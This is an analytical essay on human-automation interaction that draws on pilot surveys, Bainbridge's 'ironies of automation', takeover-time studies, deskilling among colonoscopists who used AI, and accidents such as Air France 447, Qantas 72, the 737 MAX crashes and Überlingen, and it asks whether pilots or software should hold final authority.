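*Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and Andrade, 2022) is the most recent survey of how often mode confusion occurs. The 145 pilots who answered, most of whom flew the Boeing 737, reported an average of two mode confusions in their last year of flying, though a third reported none. The outcome they reported most often was no effect on the flight, followed by a correction to the vertical path. Twelve pilots mentioned an unstabilised approach or a go-around.

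De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch pilots and estimated three automation surprises per pilot per year. Fewer than 10 per cent of these put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as the wrong height or speed.

The typical Dutch respondent made 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is about one in every 100 flights. At that rate, the 244 million jet departures that Boeing counted between 2007 and 2016 would have included about 2.4 million surprises. There were 388 accidents from all causes in that period, so at most about one surprise in 6,000 could have ended in an accident. This estimate is crude because it applies the memories of 200 volunteers to the whole world, but it suggests that crews nearly always resolve the problem.

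Automation surprises are much more common among flights that went wrong. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise* reports that the FAA's 2013 working group found them in 23 per cent of the accidents and 45 per cent of the incidents it reviewed. Errors in flying by hand were a factor in 60 per cent of those accidents, so switching the automation off also carries risks.

### Poor training or poor design

Many people in the industry attribute these events to training. They think the automation does what its designers intended, and that pilots lose track of it because they have not learned it well enough. If so, surprises should become rarer as pilots gain knowledge and experience, and airlines that train their pilots better on the same aircraft should have fewer of them. Others attribute the events to design. If they are right, surprises should cluster around the same modes in every airline and country,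 persist among experienced pilots, and become rarer when engineers change the logic or the display.

Experience seems to help. In the survey of 737-300 pilots, 54 per cent of those new to computerised cockpits said the aircraft had modes they did not understand, compared with 11 per cent of the 19 who had flown one before. Less experienced pilots in Brazil and the Netherlands also reported more trouble.

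But pilots' confusion is also concentrated in one part of the automation, as the design view predicts. American pilots complained most about vertical navigation around 1990. Thirty years of training had not removed the problem by 2021, when 89 per cent of the Brazilian pilots chose the vertical path and speed as the most confusing part of the automation.

*Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, separates the two views better than most studies. The researchers described three of five automation surprises to each airline pilot and asked what had caused them. They collected 178 usable questionnaires.

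| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots who gave only sound explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the beam leading to the runway | The turn was too sharp, as it could be by hand | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot set a lower height | It was already capturing the first height | 49% |
| Flew straight on after take-off despite a commanded turn | It does not accept turns below a certain height | 48% |
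| Did not join the approach to a new runway | The change left a gap in the stored route | 29% |
| Missed a height limit during the descent | A calculation that the crew cannot see | 21% |

In the study by Mauro and colleagues, pilots did best where the automation faced the same problem as someone flying by hand, and worst where the answer depended on hidden data and calculations. Neither their flying experience nor where they had learned about automation made a significant difference. That counts against the idea that pilots pick up the missing knowledge on the job. It does not show that training is useless, because the pilots may all have had the same sort of training. Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching pilots what each mode controls, which data it uses, what its target is and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. They doubt that designers can make the automation much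 simpler, since it has to work in a complicated world.

Boeing's researchers were more optimistic. Rosenkrans describes their concept for a system with only seven modes, which would use plain words such as "climb" or "left turn" to tell pilots what the aircraft was doing. However, a design that looks simple as a concept may need more modes once airlines and regulators add their requirements.

In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) used the Dutch survey to compare two explanations for automation surprises: complacency, meaning that pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it, and the difficulty of making sense of a complex system. They argue that if complacency were the cause, pilots would lose trust after a surprise and would need an alarm or a colleague to point it out. However, 59 per cent of pilots reported no loss of trust, and 89 per cent had noticed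 the surprise themselves. Only about a fifth gave too much trust as a cause. De Boer and Dekker conclude that complexity is the better explanation.

The results support that conclusion less firmly than they seem to. A pilot who still trusts the automation after a surprise might be complacent. The survey also asked about times when pilots had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which favours surprises they noticed themselves. Finally, 63 per cent of the pilots named a system malfunction as a cause. De Boer and Dekker treat these answers mostly as signs that the pilots misunderstood a working system, because real malfunctions are rare, but at Amsterdam the altimeter was faulty.

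Pilots' explanations may be unreliable. The Brazilian pilots most often blamed high workload and a lack of awareness. When asked for the best remedy, 35 per cent chose monitoring the mode display more closely and calling out its changes, and only 14 per cent chose better alerts. Woods and Sarter think telling pilots to watch the display more closely generally does not work, because people cannot stare at one corner of a screen while flying an approach. They want displays that show what the automation will do next, as the moving map already does for the horizontal route.

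Woods and Sarter treat a surprise as a breakdown in coordination between people and machines rather than choosing between the two views. They warn that blaming designers instead of pilots would achieve nothing. Their account fits the three accidents well, since each needed both a crew that had lost track of the automation and a system that made losing track easy. It is less helpful to an airline deciding where to spend its money. Training can fill gaps in knowledge, such as which altimeter the autothrottle uses or what "hold" means. It is unlikely to ensure that pilots notice what the automation is doing, because the 11 who strayed in the simulator had a correct display in front of them. The 2013 working group that De Boer and Dekker quote likewise concluded that training could be better but had not been able to eliminate these errors.

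### What this has to do with optimisation

Optimisation contributed little to the accidents at Nagoya, Amsterdam and San Francisco. The go-around mode at Nagoya and the autothrottles at the other two followed fixed rules, and would have been just as dangerous if nobody had tried to save fuel or time. The crews needed clearer feedback, and the Nagoya crew also needed an autopilot that disconnected when a pilot pushed against the control column.

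Vertical navigation optimises the flight path, using the aircraft's weight, the wind and the limits along the route to calculate an efficient one. It is also the mode that pilots find hardest to follow. A simpler descent would be easier to predict but would usually burn more fuel. A display of the planned path might give pilots most of that predictability without the extra fuel.

The other exception is training. Managers told Woods and Sarter that there wasn't enough time to teach the systems fully, so airlines taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service. When teaching methods improved, competition pushed airlines to shorten training rather than raise its standard. They cut knowledge that pilots seldom need, which is a form of slack.

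## Whether people can take over in time

In 2009, the crew of a Turkish airliner near Amsterdam knew they needed engine power when the stall warning sounded, but the aircraft was too low for the engines to save it. A takeover is a planned or forced transfer of control from automation to a person, and many safety plans assume that a competent person can manage one. In *Ironies of Automation*, which deals mainly with chemical plants and similar industries, Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic reasons for doubting this.

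### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The designer makes mistakes too, and the operators still have to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. This leaves them with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them. These tasks include watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

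Taking over requires manual skill. Experienced operators can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners tend to make it swing back and forth around the target. Experienced operators know in advance how far to turn a valve, so they don't have to wait for the result. Without practice, people lose this feel for how much to adjust and when. An operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may therefore make its output swing as a beginner would, and then be unable to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from the corrections. Operators also tend to have to take over after something has gone wrong, when the job is hardest.

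To take over, operators need knowledge, and people recall best what they use often. They also need time to find out what the plant is doing. In plants run by hand, operators may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over immediately can use only the few readings they have time to look at.

People also struggle to monitor an automated system. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the company installed a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than the operators, they cannot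 check those decisions in real time.

Finally, automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank starts to leak, and the leak grows by one litre a minute every minute. For an hour, a controller keeps the level steady by letting in more water, until its valve is fully open and adding an extra 60 litres a minute. Ten minutes later, the tank has lost 50 litres and the leak has reached 70 litres a minute. Without the controller, the tank would have lost 50 litres in the first ten minutes, when the leak had reached only 10 litres a minute. An operator who watched the valve instead of the level could have seen the problem much earlier.

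Something similar happened to a Boeing 747SP over the Pacific in 1985, as Strauch (2018) describes in *Ironies of Automation*, a tribute that shares Bainbridge's title. One of its four engines lost power at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course by steering harder and harder against the uneven thrust until it reached its limit. After it disengaged, the aircraft went into a steep spiral dive. The pilots regained control and landed safely in San Francisco.

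### What airline pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how well pilots' skills survive years of automation. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. All 16 had learned to fly by hand on basic instruments, but only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer) off.

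The pilots had lost little of their manual flying skill. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 8 per cent of cases with the autopilot on and 15 per cent without automated aids, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Partial automation sometimes made performance worse. After an abandoned approach, pilots missed the assigned speed in 38 per cent of cases when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but in only 6 per cent without those aids.

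The pilots had much more trouble with tasks that required them to keep track of the flight. When they had to navigate by radio beacon without the flight computer, 15 of the 16 made at least one significant error. Four did not set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum height, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the approach.

Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, after switching off the system that would have warned the pilots. When an altimeter was faulty, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 strayed from their assigned height. In another test, all the airspeed readings were wrong. Fifteen pilots worked out the problem, but 15 also flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of the group set it off at least four times. Pilots who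 said they practised puzzling indications in training did no better than the rest.

These results suggest that Bainbridge worried too much about manual control but was right to worry about knowledge and diagnosis. However, the pilots had learned to fly by hand before they moved to automated aircraft. Bainbridge warned that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The study had no measurements from before the pilots' move to automation, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. The copilot, who worked for the researchers, deliberately offered no advice, and a real colleague might have caught many of the errors.

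### Air France flight 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 had faced the same failure on 1 June 2009. Their Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, when ice blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The captain had just left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. The French accident investigation agency, BEA, reconstructed the flight from recorders that searchers recovered from the seabed two years later.

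| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic throttle |
| 11 s | A copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| About 31 s | The speed on the left display becomes correct again |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins |
| About 1 min 37 s | The captain returns |
| 4 min 12 s | Warnings of the approaching surface begin |
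| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end |

The copilot flying the aircraft took over almost at once. He moved the stick rapidly from side to side, nearly as far as it would go, and raised the nose to 11 degrees, so the aircraft climbed and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. After 44 seconds the nose was down to about 6 degrees and the roll was under control. Two seconds later the stall warning started again. The copilot selected full power and pulled the nose up, and the wings then lost lift.

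When the captain came into the cockpit, the aircraft was back at 35,000 feet and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up. Just then, the speed readings became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died.

The captain had almost 11,000 flying hours, but he had missed the minute and a half of events that explained what he was seeing. His difficulty illustrates Bainbridge's point that it takes time to learn the state of a process. The copilots had seen everything and reacted quickly, but they misunderstood what they saw.

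The sweeping stick movements look like the loss of gain and timing that Bainbridge predicted. In the previous six months, the copilot at the controls had flown 368 hours but made only 16 landings, so he had few chances to practise. However, the aircraft had just switched to a control mode that responded differently, and it had lost its full envelope protection. All three pilots had done an exercise with unreliable airspeed in the 2008–09 training season. One accident is not enough to separate the effects of lack of practice from those of fright or misleading warnings. Most of Casner's pilots also came close to a stall.

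The crew could have survived without knowing what was wrong with the instruments. An aircraft in steady cruise will keep roughly the same speed if the pilot holds the nose angle and engine power at suitable fixed settings.

### Doctors who had used AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked at how well doctors did without such a program after they had got used to one. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

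The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the change, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The true fall was probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Other things had also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took in more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or seen different kinds of patients. In the same period, the detection rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, also below the earlier rate without it. The AI may have helped less than in earlier trials, or something other than lost skill may have lowered both rates. The number of advanced adenomas per examination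 did not fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 per cent of examinations in the first phase, 31.5 per cent in the second and 30.0 per cent in the third. However, three of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, and the results for the six experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent.

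The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish ones were alternating between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once people stop using the aid. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention on days without AI. That lapse would still matter when planning for failures, because automation fails while people are still relying on it. But the evidence is thin, as the review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) found direct evidence of clinical deskilling from AI only in the Polish study.

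### Watching a system that rarely fails

The half-hour limit comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in steps for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter after that. Bainbridge overstates the difficulty in calling such monitoring "humanly impossible", because the volunteers still noticed most of the double steps. But an operator who misses a quarter of rare faults is a poor final safeguard, and a real plant may go for months without a fault.

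The 747 pilots also let their minds wander. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked them what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when they flew without aids. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed. The researchers suspect that years of inattention eroded these pilots' skills, but less skilled pilots may simply pay less attention.

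### How long drivers take

Some cars can drive themselves in certain conditions but prompt the driver to take over when they reach their limits. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 papers on how drivers respond. They define takeover time as the time from the prompt to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis of 520 cases from the literature found an overall average of 2.72 seconds, with averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds depending on the study. Another analysis, of 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, found an overall average of 1.14 seconds.

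The average takeover time is a poor basis for a design, because some drivers take much longer. Suppose takeover times average 2.7 seconds and have a typical skew towards longer times (log-normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale). Then one driver in 20 needs more than 5.5 seconds, and one in 100 needs more than 7.7. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels 90 metres in 2.7 seconds and about 257 metres in 7.7 seconds.

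The driver's first deliberate movement may also be a bad one. Liang and colleagues found that drivers with little time respond faster but tend to overreact. More time generally leads to steadier driving, but only up to a point, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Takeover times in real cars can also differ substantially from those in simulators, where researchers do much of this work. The review therefore recommends that the car estimate how long the individual driver will need and add a margin, though nobody has yet shown how best to do so.

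Some cars give drivers far less warning than they need to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real cars in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. On average, one issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. With so little warning, only a driver who was already watching the road could prevent the departure, and the automation makes drivers less likely to watch.

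### How fast systems fail

Let $T$ be the time between the first sign of a problem and the point at which nobody can prevent serious harm. A person can help only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{act}} < T$$

where the terms on the left are the times that the person needs for each step. The table compares the two sides for several systems.

| System | How fast it fails | What a person needs | What can prevent the harm |
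|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable X-29 aircraft | A deviation doubles in 0.12 seconds | About 0.2 seconds to see and respond | Flight computers and their backups |
| Car leaving its lane | About 0.5 seconds after the request | 2.7 seconds on average | An earlier request, or a driver already watching |
| Spanish grid, 2025 | 78 seconds for the main loss of generation | Minutes to switch equipment by hand | Automatic switching, or more plants scheduled the day before |
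| Air France 447 | 46 seconds to the continuous stall warning, 4 min 23 s to the end | Seconds to notice; the crew never agreed on a diagnosis | A practised response that needs no diagnosis |
| Reactor losing water | About two hours at Three Mile Island | About 20 minutes in the similar Davis-Besse event | Automatic pumps, then operators |
| Ruptured oil pipeline | Hours | Over 17 hours in Michigan in 2010 | Staff who stop pumping before they are sure |

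In the fastest cases, people can affect the outcome only through the settings, spare capacity and backups they chose beforehand. A supervisor with a stop button does not make the X-29 aircraft safer, for example. People at the controls can help when they have minutes to act, but their information will usually be incomplete.

Even hours may not be enough. When the Michigan pipeline burst, alarms sounded almost immediately in a control room in Edmonton, Canada. The operators thought the flow had only separated inside the pipe, a problem they could fix by raising the pressure. They ran the pumps twice, for nearly an hour and a half in total, and pushed more oil out through the break. They asked supervisors for help, but the supervisors accepted the same explanation. More than 800,000 gallons of oil escaped. The operators learned of the break when a company employee at the site told them.

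### Buying time

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast the process fails and how disruptive it is to stop. If shutting down is simple and causes little disruption, the equipment should do it automatically, and the operators can look for the fault afterwards. A stock exchange can pause trading for a few seconds, for example, but an airliner cannot stop in mid-air, and shutting down a power grid causes the blackout its operators want to prevent.

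If a process can safely be left for several minutes, people can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, however expensive that is. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concludes that the process should not be built.

Between these extremes, operators can save time with responses they have practised so often that they hardly need to think. Holding the nose and power steady on flight 447 would have been such a response, since it removes most of the diagnosis time from the inequality. Bainbridge warns that these responses require frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and that designers must know which failures to prepare for. If a failure requires more actions than a person can make in the time available, the equipment should carry out some of them.

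Other remedies help people notice sooner. Bainbridge wants automatic equipment to monitor unusual changes in what it controls, and to fail obviously instead of gradually. A controller on the leaking tank could sound an alarm when its valve was half open, giving the operators another 30 minutes before the level began to fall. But too many alarms make diagnosis harder, as the crew at Three Mile Island found.

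Bainbridge suggests that operators maintain their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or by practising on a simulator if that is too risky. Simulators can't prepare operators for specific faults that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general ways of solving problems as well as fixed responses. She adds that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice. A company that automates to save money has little reason to pay for this training. According to Strauch, the airline in the 2013 San Francisco crash discouraged its pilots from flying by hand, even occasionally.

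### Fewer takeovers, but harder ones

Strauch, a former investigator at the American transport safety agency NTSB, concludes that Bainbridge's ironies of automation remain unresolved. In one of his examples, from 2006, a cruise ship was wandering under automatic steering because the captain and his deputy had entered the wrong settings. They left the bridge to a second mate, who did not know this. When the ship began to turn sharply, he took manual control, and his corrections made the swings larger until the ship leaned 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. The accident matches Bainbridge's description of an operator who sets a process oscillating, but the second mate's lack of information explains it at least as well as a loss of skill.

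Strauch also acknowledges that accidents in aviation, refineries and nuclear plants have become rarer, which he attributes partly to better equipment, procedures and training. This is compatible with Bainbridge's argument. Suppose pilots have to take over 1,000 times in a million flights and fail once in 100 attempts, which causes ten accidents. Better automation cuts takeovers to 100, but pilots who get less practice now fail once in 20. Accidents fall to five, although each takeover is five times as dangerous. Accident totals therefore cannot show whether people are still good at taking over. To find out, companies have to test them, as Casner and colleagues did.

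In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to treating people as replaceable parts whose performance should match a machine's. Giving one task to a machine changes what people attend to and what they learn, though engineers often assume the rest of the work will stay the same. Bainbridge did not explicitly address this assumption. Hollnagel and Dekker also argue that trying to remove the small adjustments people make in ordinary work, through stricter rules and more automation, can make a system less safe. This is in line with Hollnagel's Safety-II, which values those adjustments.

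They are right about the hidden assumption. If the Polish results hold up, adding an aid changed how doctors worked even when it was off. But their argument includes little evidence on when variation helps. The Boeing 747 pilots with false airspeed readings ranged from one who never set off the stall warning to one who set it off 13 times, and an airline would want all of them to fly like the first. Variation is more useful to a pipeline operator with hours to question a diagnosis than to a driver with half a second to steer.

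## Who should have final authority when human and automation disagree

Designers have to decide in advance which command an aircraft will follow when its pilot and its software conflict, because there is rarely time to resolve the conflict in flight. The two largest airliner makers, Airbus and Boeing, made different choices.

### Hard limits and soft limits

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers process the pilot's commands and send electrical signals to the control surfaces, so the software can refuse a command. Airbus (2023) explains that the envelope protection on its airliners limits speed, load, bank, how far the nose points up or down, and the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle of attack gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

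In normal operation, an Airbus pilot cannot exceed certain limits, however hard they pull on the controls. According to a 2000 *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* article, which intern_mike reposted on a pilots' forum, the nose could rise no more than 30 degrees, the aircraft could bank no more than 67 degrees, and the load could not exceed 2.5 g, or two and a half times the normal force of gravity.

Boeing chose soft limits for the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner. Warnings sound and the controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pulls harder can go past it (Aviation Today, 1999). The pilot can also take direct control with a single switch, which Airbus does not provide.

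Airbus argues that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back without worrying about stalling or breaking the aircraft. The software then adds full power, retracts the speed brakes and holds the best angle for climbing. John Lauber, then in charge of safety at Airbus, pointed out that an airline pilot might rarely exceed 1.25 g in a whole career, and so has little practice near the limits.

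Boeing (2000) holds that pilots, not computers, should have final authority. John Cashman, its director of flight-crew operations, argued that a hard limit stops pilots from using some of the aircraft's capability. Engineers design airliners to withstand 50 per cent more than the 2.5 g limit, and a pilot about to hit a mountain might reasonably want to use that margin.

Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft design for the pilots' union ALPA, cited the Boeing 747SP that dived over the Pacific in 1985 after its autopilot had masked a failing engine. The crew recovered by pulling about 5 g, which tore off parts of the tail. Lauber replied that an Airbus would have lowered its nose to maintain speed long before the dive began. Both could be right, because Rogers was describing how to escape from an emergency and Lauber was describing how to prevent one.

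Extra load is available only at high speed. The most lift a wing can produce grows with the square of its speed, so if $V_s$ is the stall speed in level flight, the highest load at speed $V$ is

$$n_{\max} = \left(\frac{V}{V_s}\right)^2$$

The wing can therefore reach 2.5 g only above about 1.6 times the stall speed. On a landing approach, at about 1.3 times the stall speed, it stalls at about 1.7 g, so letting the pilot pull harder would not help. Rogers proposed a button that would allow an extra half g with each press. Lauber objected that the button could take a pilot from the edge of a stall into a stall, and that nobody had the data to develop training for it.

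Boeing and Airbus also had a commercial interest in the dispute. Boeing presented its philosophy at an air show, where it also claimed that training pilots for the 777 cost 18 to 32 per cent less than for competing aircraft. Accident records do not settle the dispute, because the most automated generation in Airbus' statistics includes Boeing's 787. That generation's low accident rate supports envelope protection in general, but does not show whether hard limits are better than soft ones.

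Hard limits also have an exception. Airbus (2023) explains that certain malfunctions reduce the protections in steps, and that pilots must then watch the limits themselves. The crew of Air France 447 lost their full protection in this way when their airspeed readings failed. A pilot may therefore get more authority when the instruments are least trustworthy.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) attributes the drop to flight control software acting on false data.

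Three units supplied the aircraft's computers with speed, height and angle of attack. One had begun to send occasional wild values. The computers normally used the average of the angle-of-attack readings from the first two units. If either reading differed too much from the middle value of the three, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next pair of readings without comparing them with the third.

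This filter removed almost every spike, but it failed when a second spike was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the start of the first. The faulty unit gave an angle of 50.6 degrees and the working one 2.3, so the computers used their average, about 26 degrees. They responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down.

The captain, who was flying by hand, immediately pulled back on his stick, but it had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet before returning to its original height. The movement threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling, and at least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, less sharply, and the captain's stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

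The captain had better information than the software was using. Before the first drop, he had noticed that his speed and height displays were fluctuating, compared them with the other cockpit displays, and stopped relying on them. With soft limits, he might have reduced the drop by pulling harder. But the drop began so abruptly that many of the people without seat belts would probably still have been hurt.

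The designers had also limited the harm a false command could do. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acts only after the high reading has lasted two seconds, and the computers reject a unit whose reading is wrong for more than one second. Another function, which added to the drop at cruising speed, does not operate during an approach. The ATSB concluded that the fault was very unlikely to have caused anything worse. It knew of no other such case in over 28 million flight hours.

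Airbus kept its hard limits. The ATSB reports that the company gave crews a procedure for dealing with the faulty unit and then redesigned the filter.

A similar event happened in October 2025, but this time the automation both caused the error and corrected it. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* reports that the aircraft pitched down for four or five seconds before its autopilot corrected the movement. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* reports 22 minor injuries and a loss of about 100 feet. Airbus (2025) warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need, and asked airlines to install protection immediately. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported that about 6,000 jets might need the fix.

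### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in a different position on the wing. These changes affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that MCAS was meant to make the MAX feel like the older model. It tilted the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down, so a pilot raising the nose had to pull harder.

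MCAS used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor gave a false reading. The captain's control column began to shake as the aircraft took off, warning of a stall that was not happening. Further alerts showed that the speed and height displays disagreed. MCAS could act only with the wing flaps up, so it started to push the nose down after the crew retracted them.

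The captain brought the nose back up with a thumb switch that moves the stabiliser. MCAS then reset itself and pushed the nose down again. After 21 activations, the captain handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The captain had not mentioned how often he was using the switch, so the first officer may not have known that he needed to keep using it.

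Pulling back on the column normally stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down. Boeing had disabled this safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS was supposed to work when the pilot was pulling. Pulling back therefore stopped a faulty autopilot but not a faulty MCAS, and pilots could not tell which one was moving the stabiliser.

Timberg, Gregg and Halsey (2018), in *Pilots ‘completely in the dark’ on 737 control override lack*, reported that Boeing had not prominently warned pilots of this change. Investigators for the US House Transportation Committee (2020) found that Boeing had hidden the existence of MCAS from 737 MAX pilots, and that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing had nevertheless assumed that pilots could deal with a malfunction, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737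 MAX design, report says*. The committee's *Final Committee Report* adds that Boeing rejected an indicator light for MCAS.

Formally, the pilots still had final authority, because two switches in the cockpit cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. Indonesian investigators found that another crew had used them the day before, on the same aircraft with the same fault, and landed safely. In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also cut the power after a false sensor reading. But the aircraft was flying very fast, and they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

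The FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's control over the stabiliser as separate safety issues. A Senate Commerce Committee document quotes the agency as explaining that the new software compares both sensors to detect a failed one. AVweb reports that MCAS can no longer give multiple nose-down commands and that the redesign limits total nose-down movement. The crew can now overcome any MCAS command by pulling on the column.

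Boeing had insisted on the pilot's final authority, yet the MAX accidents happened to its aircraft, and the committee found that MCAS broke the company's own design guidelines. Knowing that Boeing favours the pilot and Airbus the computer would therefore not have helped anyone predict which aircraft had the more dangerous software. On both the MAX and Qantas Flight 72, the software acted on a false angle-of-attack reading from one source. The false command on the Airbus was brief and limited, whereas MCAS could repeat its command until the crew lost control.

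### Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, TCAS tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany.

One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic at two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and a visual warning of conflicts on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him.

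About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the cargo plane to descend. The cargo crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions and repeated his own. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

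The German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev crew had reason to think the controller took precedence. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision between two airliners over Japan in 2001. After Überlingen, the UN aviation body ICAO made clear that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them to do the opposite.

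TCAS had better information than the controller in those last seconds, because it measured the distance between the aircraft about once a second while the controller had an older radar picture. It had also coordinated its instructions to the two crews. An instruction to climb is safe only if the other aircraft does not climb too, so a crew that follows its own judgement can make the other crew's instruction dangerous. The cargo crew followed its TCAS instruction and was still killed. Engineers later improved TCAS's ability to reverse its instructions when one aircraft does not comply.

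The new rule settled which of two conflicting instructions pilots should follow. It did not take the controls away from them, and on most airliners they still have to carry out the manoeuvre.

### What should settle a conflict

These cases suggest that authority should go to the human or the automation, whichever has better information about the particular conflict, even if the other is usually more reliable. The Qantas captain knew that one source of data was bad, whereas the Zurich controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given the crews. Software can sometimes make this comparison itself, as the redesigned MCAS does when its sensors disagree.

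Better information helps only if there is time to use it. The Lion Air crew had several minutes, and might have cut the power to the stabiliser if they had known about MCAS. The Tupolev's crew had less than a minute and could not check whether the controller or TCAS was right. When there is so little time, people need a rule they have learned beforehand.

Designers also have to compare the harm from a person wrongly overriding the automation with the harm from the automation wrongly overriding a person. A pilot who wrongly overrides stall protection near the ground may crash. A pilot who cannot override a false command from the automation may also crash if the command is powerful enough, but a brief, weak command may only injure or frighten people.

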